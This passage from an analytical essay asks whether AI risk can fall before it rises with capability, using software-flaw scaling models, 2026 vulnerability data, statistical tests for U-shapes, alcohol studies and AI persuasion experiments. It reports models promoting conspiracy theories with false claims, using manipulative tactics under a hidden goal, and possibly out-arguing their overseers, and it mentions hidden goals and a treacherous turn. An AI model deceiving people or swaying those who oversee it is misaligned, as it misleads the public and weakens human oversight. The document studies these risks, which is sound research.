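Risk is lowest at level 3. But until a takeover happens, someone who counts accidents sees only the second column, which improves with every step. At level 4, the accident record is the best so far, even though the risk is more than twice what it was at level 3.

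The accident rate can therefore fall whether a system's goals are harmless, hidden or badly specified. To tell these cases apart, researchers need evidence about the goals themselves or about what the system does when it has a real chance to act on them. Their findings from AI agents matter most for autonomy.

### Attackers first, defenders later

Risk can also rise before it falls. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask what happens when attackers and defenders both put more into a conflict. One of their examples is the search for flaws in software. A flaw that only the attacker has found is a "zero-day", which the attacker can use and the defender doesn't know to fix. In their model, a flaw that both sides find is of no use to the attacker.

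Suppose a program has N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them at random. The attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D. Each of the attacker's flaws has a D/N chance of being one that the defender has also found, so the expected number of zero-days is:

S = A × (N − D)/N

Neither A nor D can be larger than N. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws found by each side | Expected zero-days |
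|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

At first, the attacker and defender mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more openings. Later, the defender has found most of the flaws, and few are left for the attacker to find alone. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the first phase gap exploitation, the second defensive saturation, and the whole pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

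If zero-days are a fair stand-in for risk, then risk rises and then falls as tools for finding flaws improve, so stopping at a moderate level of capability would leave risk at its highest.

Whether better tools help defenders at first also depends on how many flaws are already known. If human researchers had already found five of the ten flaws on each side before AI arrived, better tools would help defenders from the first step. Someone who saw only this falling half of the curve could mistake it for the start of a risk reversal, although nothing in the model would make risk rise again.

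Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern. Full defence of any one point must stop attacks there, and the defender must eventually be able to defend every point fully. Before that, the attacker must be able to get well ahead at one or more points. The attack as a whole must achieve something if it succeeds at even one point, and almost nothing if it fails at every point.

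Missile defence probably fails the condition about defending every point, because interceptors would interfere with one another. If each incoming missile faces one interceptor with an 80% chance of hitting it, then on average 2 missiles out of 10 get through, or 20 out of 100, so increasing the numbers on both sides helps only the attacker.

Software may not meet the conditions either. The simple model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. If programmers add them faster than defenders find them, the search never reaches saturation. The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use similar tools and tend to find the same flaws, defenders do better than the table shows.

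Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that this kind of reasoning doesn't fit most companies, because it assumes that defenders respond to danger by investing more. They cite a British government finding that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Suppose a slow defender makes a quarter of the attacker's effort in our formula. With ten flaws, zero-days then peak at 7.5 instead of 2.5, and they don't disappear until the attacker's effort reaches 40 units instead of 10.

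Defenders may also fix only a share f of the flaws they find. If attackers can still use the rest, the attacker has A × (N − fD)/N usable flaws. If both sides search with equal effort, this number starts to fall before the search is complete only if f is more than one half. Otherwise it rises until both sides have found every flaw, and then stays constant.

*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) gives a reason why repair might lag. Attackers can adapt to the defences they meet, but defenders have to turn each discovery into a change that doesn't break anything else. In Bono's model, attackers' AI strengthens their attacks and makes defenders' AI less effective. Defenders can offset some of this by sharing information, so that signs of an attack on one system help them detect attacks on others.

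That model can produce a risk reversal, although Bono does not present it as one. Suppose attackers' and defenders' AI both reach level x. Stronger attacks multiply the odds of a break-in by √(1 + x), and AI defences divide them by 1 + 2x/(1 + x). These functions are invented but satisfy Bono's assumptions. If the chance of a break-in is 20% without AI, it falls to 15% at level 1, returns to 20% at about level 6.5 and reaches 26% at level 15. The benefit of defensive AI grows quickly at first, then levels off as attackers learn to get around it, while attacks keep getting stronger.

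So cybersecurity could fit either order, depending on whether defenders can eventually close every gap or attackers can keep opening new ones. In Bono's model, each side also chooses how much to invest, so attackers and defenders may not improve together as they do in the example.

### What the 2026 figures on software flaws can show

AI has recently become very good at finding flaws, so 2026 is a partial test of these models. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November.

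Attackers have not used these flaws at nearly the same pace. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), an article from the security group Cisco Talos, reports that the number of recorded flaws more than doubled in a year, while the number known to have been used in attacks grew by 37%. Attackers had used only 3 of the 975 flaws that Microsoft announced in September. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) examined 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help and confirmed attacks using 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is about the same as for flaws in general.

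Garrity, who works for the security firm VulnCheck, also compared newly exploited flaws with newly recorded ones. The ratio fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. The latest drop came from recorded flaws rising by 45% over the previous six months while exploited flaws rose by 10%, so it is not evidence of lower risk. Attackers also became faster, with the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of its use falling from 120 days to 80.

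Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports a different count by Google's threat researchers, who found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds per month. The researchers attribute the increase mainly to fast attacks on high-risk flaws rather than to a surge in new zero-days, and think attackers may be using AI to study published fixes. In one case, an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust software, and attackers were exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure.

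Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out the possibility that attackers can learn about a flaw from its published fix and use it against anyone who hasn't installed the fix. A discovery by defenders may therefore protect companies that update quickly while increasing the danger to the slow ones that Murphy and Stone describe.

Flaws seem to be fixed more slowly than they are found. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives other organisations access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software, and it also reports flaws to open-source projects itself. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings and 217 fixes by November, including nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives newer figures of 5,087 flaws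 in open-source projects and 629 confirmed fixes, or about 12%.

Both shares are far below one half, but they are poor estimates of f because many of the findings are recent and many are unconfirmed. As of October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates and said it lacked the people to check the rest. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that the public list leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own software. The real share of fixes could be much higher.

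The rise in duplicate findings might be good news for defenders. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 2 duplicates in September, and VulnCheck counted about 1,654 by November. If these are flaws that somebody else had already reported, different searchers are increasingly finding the same ones. But repeated reports from the same searcher would also raise the number.

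The rise in exploited flaws fits the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, but it fits a curve that never comes down equally well. The quantity in their formula is the number of flaws that attackers know about and defenders don't, which nobody can count because attackers keep such flaws secret. Counts of exploited flaws also don't measure damage, since one flaw in widely used software can matter more than a hundred others. To say how much of the rise comes from AI, researchers would need to compare it with what would have happened without AI.

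Dontje expects the number of new flaws to level off and then decline once people have worked through the backlog in old code and use AI to check new code as they write it. If this saturation argument is right, the same amount of searching should turn up fewer flaws in old code, and the list of unfixed flaws should get shorter. In Anthropic's public figures, that list was still growing in November.

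### The safety tax

The same rise and fall may apply to the effort that AI safety needs. The safety tax is the amount people must spend on safety, for each unit they spend on capability, to keep risk acceptable. At a tax of 10%, a developer spends one dollar on safety for every ten on capability. Some safety problems have a lasting solution, as when builders learn to use fire-resistant materials, while others, such as computer security, need continuing work.

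For existential risks from AI, the tax is plausibly highest when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as capable as people would find it hard to build up power of their own, and companies could watch for attempts. Designers of far more advanced systems could draw on a mature science of how to make minds safe. Between these stages, systems would already be very dangerous, but the science would be unfinished. AI might also automate capability research sooner than safety research, because progress in capability is easier to measure.

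The argument for the later decline is weaker than the argument for the rise. It assumes that people get through the dangerous middle stage, and that what they learn there still applies to new kinds of system. If new designs bring new problems, the tax could peak several times. It might also never rise above its long-run level.

Even if the tax does peak, the effort needed is a different quantity from risk, which also depends on the effort people actually make. Suppose the tax needed is 5% at first, 40% in the middle and 10% at the end:

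- If people pay 20% throughout, they pay too little only in the middle, so risk probably rises and then falls.
- If they always pay exactly what is needed, risk stays at the level they chose to accept.
- If they pay 40% in the middle and then relax to 2%, the end could be the most dangerous stage.

If the safety tax has two peaks and the payment stays constant, risk could fall after the first peak and rise again towards the second. This would look like a risk reversal on a graph that began at the first peak. But the low point between the peaks might still be more dangerous than a world without AI, because a lower safety tax means only that the danger has become easier to control.

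### Questions to ask about a claimed dip in risk

When someone says that a modest amount of a capability makes the world safer, these questions help to decide whether there is a mechanism behind the claim:

- Which severe harms does the capability prevent at modest levels, and how?
- Why would that protection outweigh the harm at those levels, if the same skill can serve both?
- At higher levels, why would protection level off or harm speed up?
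- Will people do their part, such as installing fixes or spending AI's time on safety work?
- Is risk itself falling, or only the part that people can see?
- Does the claim concern staying at a level or passing through it?
- Does the curve start from a world without the capability, or partway down from an earlier peak?

If nobody can answer the first two questions, there is no reason to expect risk to dip, even if everyone agrees that the capability becomes dangerous later.

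## Testing for a turning point in the evidence

A good mechanism shows only that risk could fall and then rise as capability increases. To test this, researchers need measurements or estimates of risk at several capability levels, preferably starting from a world without the capability. The evidence supports a turning point only if risk falls over the lower levels and rises over the higher ones, both by more than chance would explain.

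The data also have to cover levels on both sides of the turning point. In Case B, where risk was lowest at level 4, a researcher who saw only levels 0 to 4 would conclude that the capability reduces risk, and one who saw only levels 4 to 8 would conclude that it increases risk.

### Curves that bend without turning

Researchers usually look for a U-shape by fitting the equation y = a + bx + dx² to the data. They often report one if the squared term is statistically significant (chance alone would rarely produce one so large) and the lowest point of the fitted curve lies within the data. But a significant squared term shows only that the relationship is curved, so a relationship that falls steeply and then levels off can also produce one.

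In this invented example, risk falls at every step:

| Capability level | Actual risk | Risk on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 37.9 |
| 1 | 24 | 26.4 |
| 2 | 16 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 12 | 11.6 |
| 4 | 10 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 9 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 8 | 9.6 |

The squared term is significant (p = 0.006), and the fitted curve is lowest at about level 4.7, well within the range of the data. By the usual standard, this counts as a U-shape with a turning point, although the actual risk never rises.

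Lind and Mehlum (2010), in *With or Without U?*, proposed a stricter test. The fitted curve must slope down at the lowest observed level and up at the highest, and both slopes must be statistically significant. If the data run from level L to level H, the conditions are:

b + 2dL < 0 and b + 2dH > 0

An equivalent test at the 5% significance level requires the 90% confidence interval for the turning point to lie entirely inside the observed range. This catches cases in which the apparent turning point is so close to the end of the data that the curve may not turn at all. Lind and Mehlum applied the test to data on income and inequality in 29 countries, where the supposed pattern is a hump. The test supported a hump, but the evidence was weaker than the usual method had suggested, because the slope at the richest end was only just significant.

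Our invented data also pass this test. The fitted slope is −12.9 at level 0 and +3.4 at level 6, and the positive slope is significant (p = 0.047). The data pass because the test assumes that the true curve is quadratic. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, calls this assumption strong, unjustified and untestable, and reports that in realistic conditions quadratic regressions can find a U-shape 100% of the time when there is none.

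Simonsohn's alternative, published in full in 2018, is to fit one straight line to the low values and another to the high values. There is a U-shape if the lines slope in opposite directions and each slope is significant. The lines don't have to meet, because each one only estimates the average slope in its part of the range. The hard part is deciding where to split the data, and Simonsohn's procedure picks a point that shifts statistical power from the stronger line to the weaker one.

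In our example, the line through levels 0 to 3 has a slope of −9.2 and the line through levels 4 to 6 has a slope of −1. Wherever we split the data, the second line slopes down, so the test does not detect a U-shape.

The same problem has turned up in research on AI. A study of 188 workers and their supervisors reported that people are most creative when they use AI moderately. In *Bending Over Backwards*, Simonsohn (2025) reanalysed the data and found no significant decline at high levels of use (p = 0.81). About 38% of the workers had rated their AI use between 1 and 2 on a seven-point scale, and fewer than 10% between 6 and 7. Creativity rose steeply among the many light users and then flattened. A quadratic curve can't flatten and stay flat, so it turned down at the top, where there was little data to constrain it. When Simonsohn removed the lightest users, the downturn disappeared, even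 though all the heavy users remained.

The data included so few heavy users that a real decline would have been hard to detect, so a p-value of 0.81 doesn't prove that heavy use is harmless. Data on AI capabilities will often be sparse at the high end too, because the most capable systems are also the newest and have been observed for the least time.

### The dip in deaths among moderate drinkers

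Even a real dip in the data may have another cause. Alcohol is probably the best-known example. For decades, studies that followed large groups of people found that light drinkers had lower death rates than heavy drinkers or non-drinkers. One such study, *The association of lifetime alcohol use with mortality and cancer risk* (2018), found that the combined risk of cancer or death was lowest at one to five drinks a week, and about 7% higher for never-drinkers than for light drinkers.

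People don't choose at random whether to drink, and some non-drinkers are former drinkers who stopped because they were ill. Suppose that 10% of lifetime non-drinkers die during a study, and that light drinking raises this to 11%. Suppose also that there is one ill former drinker for every four lifetime non-drinkers, and that 20% of these former drinkers die. If researchers put both kinds of non-drinker in one group, its death rate is 12%, and light drinking seems to save lives.

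In *Association Between Daily Alcohol Intake and Risk of All-Cause Mortality*, Zhao, Stockwell and colleagues (2023) examined 107 studies with more than 4.8 million participants. Only 21 of the studies compared drinkers strictly with lifetime non-drinkers. Before adjustment, people who had up to about two drinks a day were 15% less likely to die than non-drinkers. After the researchers adjusted for bias from the mixed comparison groups and for other differences between the studies, the gap shrank to 7% and was no longer statistically significant. Heavy drinkers still had a higher death rate than non-drinkers, and the rate was 35% higher for those who drank the most.

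The rise at high levels is well established, but the fall at low levels is not. Zhao and colleagues have not ruled out the fall, because the adjusted estimate is compatible with anything from a 15% reduction in deaths to a 1% increase.

Removing former drinkers doesn't solve the whole problem, because light drinkers also tend to have better diets, more exercise and higher incomes. Researchers have turned to Mendelian randomisation, which compares people whose genes make them likely to drink more with people whose genes make them likely to drink less. Since people don't choose their genes, wealth and illness should distort the comparison less. The epidemiologist Sinclair Carr, interviewed in *A clearer picture of drinking and disease* (Laine Perfas, 2026), explained that many of these studies found no link between drinking and heart disease, whereas conventional studies had suggested some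 protection.

Carr's own review of the evidence, *A review of the relationship between dimensions of alcohol consumption* (2026), covers 20 genetic studies of heart disease. Most found either no effect or harm, but only three of the 20 tested for a curve. A study that assumes a straight-line relationship can't find a dip even if there is one. The review concludes that the genetic evidence is not enough to rule out a dip, and that for now estimates of alcohol's effect on heart disease should rely mainly on the conventional studies.

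### Which harms go into the total

Three large publications on alcohol appeared in May and June 2026, and they don't fully agree, partly because alcohol's effect depends on the disease. *Health effects associated with alcohol consumption* (Dai, Nicholson and colleagues, 2026) combined 843 studies of 20 diseases. Cancer risks rose from the first drink. For type 2 diabetes, risk was lowest at 18 grams of alcohol a day, or nearly two of the study's ten-gram drinks, and returned to the non-drinkers' level at 47 grams. For the most common kind of heart disease, the turning point was 52 grams and risk returned to the non-drinkers' level at 99 grams, but the evidence was so inconsistent that alcohol may not protect against the disease at all.

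The shape of the total therefore depends on how common each disease is. According to Dai and colleagues' central estimates, one drink a day lowers the risk of heart disease by 8% and raises the risk of colorectal cancer by 17%. If we take these figures at face value and count only these two diseases, the effect differs between populations:

| Cases without alcohol | Cases at one drink a day | Change |
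|---|---|---|
| 90 heart disease, 10 cancer | 94.5 | −5.5% |
| 50 heart disease, 50 cancer | 104.5 | +4.5% |

The biology is the same in both rows. Dai and colleagues make a similar point about age and see no single safe threshold for everyone. Older people, who have more heart disease, may get some benefit from light drinking that younger people don't. Their analysis also left out injuries, some of which drinkers cause to other people. Including injuries would add to the harm.

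The US government's Alcohol Intake and Health Study combined risks for the diseases that alcohol affects, weighting each by its share of deaths. The study found no protective effect even at low levels of drinking, according to Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that about 1 person in 1,000 dies early because of alcohol at one drink a day, and about 1 in 25 at two drinks a day. The original dip came from a different method, which counted all deaths among drinkers and non-drinkers. *Alcohol Intake and Health Methodology for Public Comment* explains that such a count includes deaths from conditions that alcohol has not been shown to affect.

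Those unrelated deaths can serve as a check. If light drinkers also die less often from causes that alcohol can't influence, something other than alcohol is protecting them. Researchers could use the same check for AI. If companies with AI security tools have fewer break-ins than companies without them, but also fewer office fires, they may simply be better run. Companies that dropped an AI tool after an accident would be like ill former drinkers, so researchers shouldn't count them as companies that never used it.

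### Safeguards that improve along with capability

With AI, the tendency of safeguards to improve along with capability can also produce a false dip. Suppose these are the yearly harms from two models, again in invented figures:

| Model | With weak safeguards | With strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Older, less capable | 10 | 4 |
| Newer, more capable | 15 | 6 |

If the developer released the older model with weak safeguards and the newer one with strong safeguards, people would see harm fall from 10 to 6. The safeguards would account for the entire fall, since the extra capability raises harm by half under either set of safeguards. But people might wrongly conclude that greater capability made the newer model safer.

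More data of the same kind would not help, because nobody used the old model with the new safeguards or the new model without them. Researchers could test both combinations, but those tests would measure what a model can do, and researchers would still have to estimate how much harm would follow.

If the developer later weakened or removed the safeguards, harm would rise again, and the whole record would look exactly like a risk reversal.

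### Harms that leave few records

Incident counts are also a poor measure of risk. Attackers reveal little about their operations, especially the failed ones, and victims may keep quiet to protect their reputations. Better detection can raise the count even when the danger is falling. The count also leaves out any danger that has not yet led to harm, including the hidden misbehaviour in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

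The most severe harms are the hardest to count because they are rare. Three years without a catastrophe are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any yearly chance of one up to 63%. After ten such years, the limit is still 26%. A fall in the risk from 5% a year to 2%, followed by a rise to 10%, would matter a great deal, but nobody could detect it in a record this short.

This is less of a problem for frequent harms, such as car crashes, or for effects that researchers can test directly, such as changes of opinion after a conversation. But even a clear turning point in those would not show where the risk of catastrophe turns, because catastrophe may depend on different abilities.

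Where there are no records, researchers can ask experts, even about levels of capability that don't exist yet. But the high end of the curve is then a forecast.

### Estimates for cyberattacks with current and future AI

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) makes such estimates for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. For each kind, it calculates the expected damage per year in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt.

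They did this for three levels of capability. At the baseline, attackers get no real help from AI. The "current" level is that of the best systems in October 2025, measured on two sets of hacking tasks. At the "saturated" level, AI can reliably do all the tasks in both sets. At least three levels are needed to show a fall followed by a rise, but three can't show precisely where the turn is.

The researchers took the baseline figures from historical data and expert review. To estimate the effect of AI, they approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine made estimates for one scenario, attacks on small companies with ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They did this in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with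 different backgrounds, and one human expert looked for implausible answers.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage rose from the baseline to the current level and rose again at the saturated level. In the other two, government espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, it fell at the current level and then rose at the saturated level. These two look like risk reversals at first sight.

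Murray and colleagues suggest two causes that work together. The simulated experts thought that current AI might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. The model also multiplies its four factors, so small effects compound. If each factor falls by a tenth, expected damage falls by about a third. But the experts also acknowledged that attackers as skilled as government spies could probably limit the problem. Such attackers could presumably also stop using a tool that made their attacks worse.

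The other cause is an artefact of the estimates. For quantities such as damage, the models use a distribution whose average is:

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline estimate of damage per attack runs from $1 million to $100 million, with $10 million most likely. The average, or expected damage, is $23.5 million. If a simulated expert keeps the same most likely figure but narrows the range to between $5 million and $15 million, expected damage falls by more than half, to $10 million. The simulated experts often narrowed the ranges in this way.

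There are other reasons to distrust the two dips. Both are in scenarios that the human experts did not estimate. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the humans' figures implied that risk rises steadily as AI masters harder tasks, while the simulated experts' figures went up and down. Some of those falls make no sense, since the instructions said that an AI able to do a harder task could also do all the easier ones. The humans' steady rise isn't conclusive either, because they saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give a higher figure for each harder one.

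The models also could not have shown the kind of protective effect that a risk reversal normally needs, because they leave out defenders' use of AI. The researchers excluded it on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster, and they chose only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers noticeably. In the notation used earlier, they estimated the added harm H(c) but not the protective effect P(c), so total risk could rise or fall even when their estimates rise.

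The models do keep capability separate from safeguards, because they assume at every level that attackers can use the AI without restrictions. Murray and colleagues present the figures as illustrations and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They say the models could readily be extended to include defenders. To look for a risk reversal with these models, a researcher would need to add defenders, as well as attacks that AI might do more to prevent than to assist.

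## Which kind of reversal persuasion shows

Researchers can test persuasion more directly than most dangerous capabilities, because they can ask people what they believe, have them talk to an AI and ask again. More than 100,000 people have taken part in the experiments described below, almost all of which measure how much an AI system can change people's minds. To find a risk reversal, researchers would also have to work out how those changes affect the risk of severe harm, and hardly anyone has tried.

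### How each effect should change with skill

A system's level of persuasive skill is how far it shifts people's beliefs or behaviour when told to try. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A risk estimate must cover both, because someone who wants to mislead the public will use whichever works better.

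The effects that people expect from persuasive AI probably start at different levels:

| Effect | Kind | How it should change with skill |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting dangerous false beliefs | Protective effect | Starts early, then levels off once everyone who will listen has heard the facts |
| Helping rivals agree | Protective effect | Grows while both sides trust the AI, and could shrink if either suspects it of steering them |
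| Teaching and health advice | Ordinary benefit | Starts early, then levels off |
| Mass deception | Added harm | Might start early, because cheap volume can make up for modest skill, and keeps growing |
| Concentrated power | Added harm | Grows as the best systems pull ahead of their rivals |
| AI swaying those who oversee it | Added harm | Close to zero until AI can out-argue trained reviewers, then steep |

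The benefits of persuasion level off. For example, once a student practises every day, a more persuasive tutor can't add much.

How total risk changes as capability rises depends largely on how much skill mass deception takes. If it needed a lot, all three harms would start only at high capability levels, and persuasion would have the early protection and late harm that a risk reversal requires. But if a system that can talk people out of a falsehood can equally well talk them into one, protection and harm start at the same level.

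The evidence on helping rivals agree is thin. The closest study is probably *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), in which some people reflected on a policy with an AI's guidance before a group discussion and others did not. Opinions moved in the same direction in every group, but at different stages. The researchers acknowledge that an opinion shift during AI-guided reflection could come from careful thought or from the AI steering people.

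### Experiments with conspiracy theories

There is far more evidence on correcting and spreading false beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system and then rated their belief again. The researchers randomly assigned the system to argue for or against the theory. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

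| System | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with almost no safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only true claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

In the first two studies, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading a conspiracy theory as at countering it, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. The standard model's safeguards made no noticeable difference, since the model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations.

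In the third study, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds and left the fall almost unchanged. Part of the reason is that the model didn't promote the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In these conversations, it often began to list accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When the model did promote the theory, it was still only 64% as effective as the standard model. The remaining effect came mostly from true but misleading statements, for example ones that left out context.

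The fourth study used newer models. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 (not in the table) to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, and average belief fell by 14 points. The other three models followed the instruction in 88% to 97% of conversations. When they promoted theories, 41% of Claude's claims were false, as were 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's.

The average effects were similar in both directions, but other results favoured the truth. In the first study, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The AI seems to have convinced many people that a theory might have some truth to it, and a smaller number that they should drop it altogether.

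Costello and colleagues also asked participants in the fourth study to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. When Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for a theory, the share willing to post in its favour rose by only 4 to 9 points, which could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public, where a false claim can damage their reputation. However, the posts were hypothetical, because it would have been unethical to get people to spread conspiracy theories.

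Corrections worked well too. In the first study, the AI had a second conversation with the participants it had misled, in which it admitted the deception and rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points lower than before the experiment. But outside an experiment, many people who have been misled never hear a correction. If uncorrected people stay 13.6 points higher and corrected people end up 5.8 points lower, about 70% of the people an AI misleads would have to hear the correction to bring average belief back to where it started.

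Protection also seems to work when little is known. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited believers in conspiracy theories within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. An AI that argued against the theory lowered belief by about 7 points in each case, compared with a conversation about something else. It also did better than a list of the known facts.

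Some effects may have lasted. Two months later, people from the Trump experiment who had discussed their theory with the AI were less likely to suspect a cover-up of a second assassination attempt. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no effect on theories about a new shooting, but slightly less belief in conspiracies in general. The conversations about Kirk had no effect on support for political violence, which is more relevant to severe harm, but that support was already so low that it had little room to fall.

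### What makes an AI system more persuasive

The conspiracy experiments compare instructions and models, but provide little evidence about how persuasion grows with capability. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 percentage points to its effect on opinions.

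OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. The difference lay in post-training, the further training that a company gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The researchers expected a hundredfold increase in computing power to add only 3.2 points. Prompting models to focus on facts and evidence also raised their average effect, from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

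Post-training can also make small models more persuasive. The researchers took a model small enough to run on a laptop, had it write at least a dozen candidate replies at each turn and used a second model to pick the most persuasive. Its effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the older GPT-4o. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained another small model on persuasive arguments and tested it on 835 people. The training made its texts modestly more persuasive (0.30 standard deviations), but a further stage of training the model to prefer the stronger of two arguments added nothing.

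Changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, the share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for the newer version of GPT-4o than for the older one. When the researchers told the newer version to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The models probably persuaded people by making many claims, and became less accurate because they made so many. Lying did not seem to be what persuaded people, since a large model that Hackenburg and colleagues told to make up information became less accurate but no more persuasive.

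Newer models are more persuasive than political advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. A conversation with AI raised support for one immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video, although the conversation usually took seven turns and the video lasted at most a minute. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Telling models to concentrate on information did not make them more persuasive overall, and it made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, so it isn't a reliable way to raise a model's skill.

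Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India for *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). The model had a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, money or health. The researchers told it to use particular manipulative tactics in some conversations and not to deceive anyone in others. It used the tactics when told to and could change both beliefs and behaviour, but using them more often did not reliably make it more successful. Counting manipulative remarks in a transcript is therefore a poor measure of skill.

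The most direct comparison of AI and human persuasion comes from the 2026 contests by Hackenburg and colleagues. Champion debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. The researchers made 318 estimates of how persuasive individual humans were, and none was higher than the AI average.

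The AI had a large advantage because it could write nearly 300 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers coached the debaters and held the AI to human speed and length, the two sides tied. This suggests that AI wins by supplying more information, not by using some special psychological technique.

Part of the effect may come from the listeners. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants debated a matter of opinion with an AI, but some thought it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI saw little point in trying to change its mind, so they argued back less, and it persuaded them more.

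### The direction of the effect and the level of skill

In most of these experiments, people moved in whatever direction the researchers had told the AI to argue. The main exceptions, GPT-5.2 and the truth-constrained GPT-4o, were no less able to make the arguments but had limits on what they would say. Persuasive skill alone doesn't determine whether people end up better or worse informed.

The conspiracy studies also suggest that AI's ability to raise belief and its ability to lower it grow together. With standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points or fell by 12.9. For Claude, Gemini and Grok, the simple averages are a rise of 20.1 and a fall of 20.3. Both effects grew by more than half and remained similar in size. The comparison is rough because the samples were separate and the later study explicitly allowed the models to invent evidence.

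No study found risk falling and then rising as skill grew, and none was designed to look for it. The closest evidence is the accuracy of claims in the 2025 experiments. Among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, larger ones were more accurate. But GPT-4.5, one of the largest models, made inaccurate claims more than 30% of the time, about 13 percentage points more often than the much older GPT-3.5. Accuracy could therefore seem to improve with size and then get worse. But companies had trained the largest models in different ways, and that training, like a change in safeguards, could explain the drop.

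### The case for a risk reversal

These results can still support a good case for a risk reversal. Correcting false beliefs doesn't seem to take much skill. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested what an AI needs to weaken belief in a conspiracy theory. A version that gave facts and counterarguments without being instructed to persuade lowered belief by 11.6 points, about as much as the version that was trying to persuade. Shorter replies, or a warning that the AI would try to change people's minds, made little difference. The effect was clearly weaker only when the AI could not use evidence and reasoned argument. If facts are enough, a modest system may already provide most of the protection.

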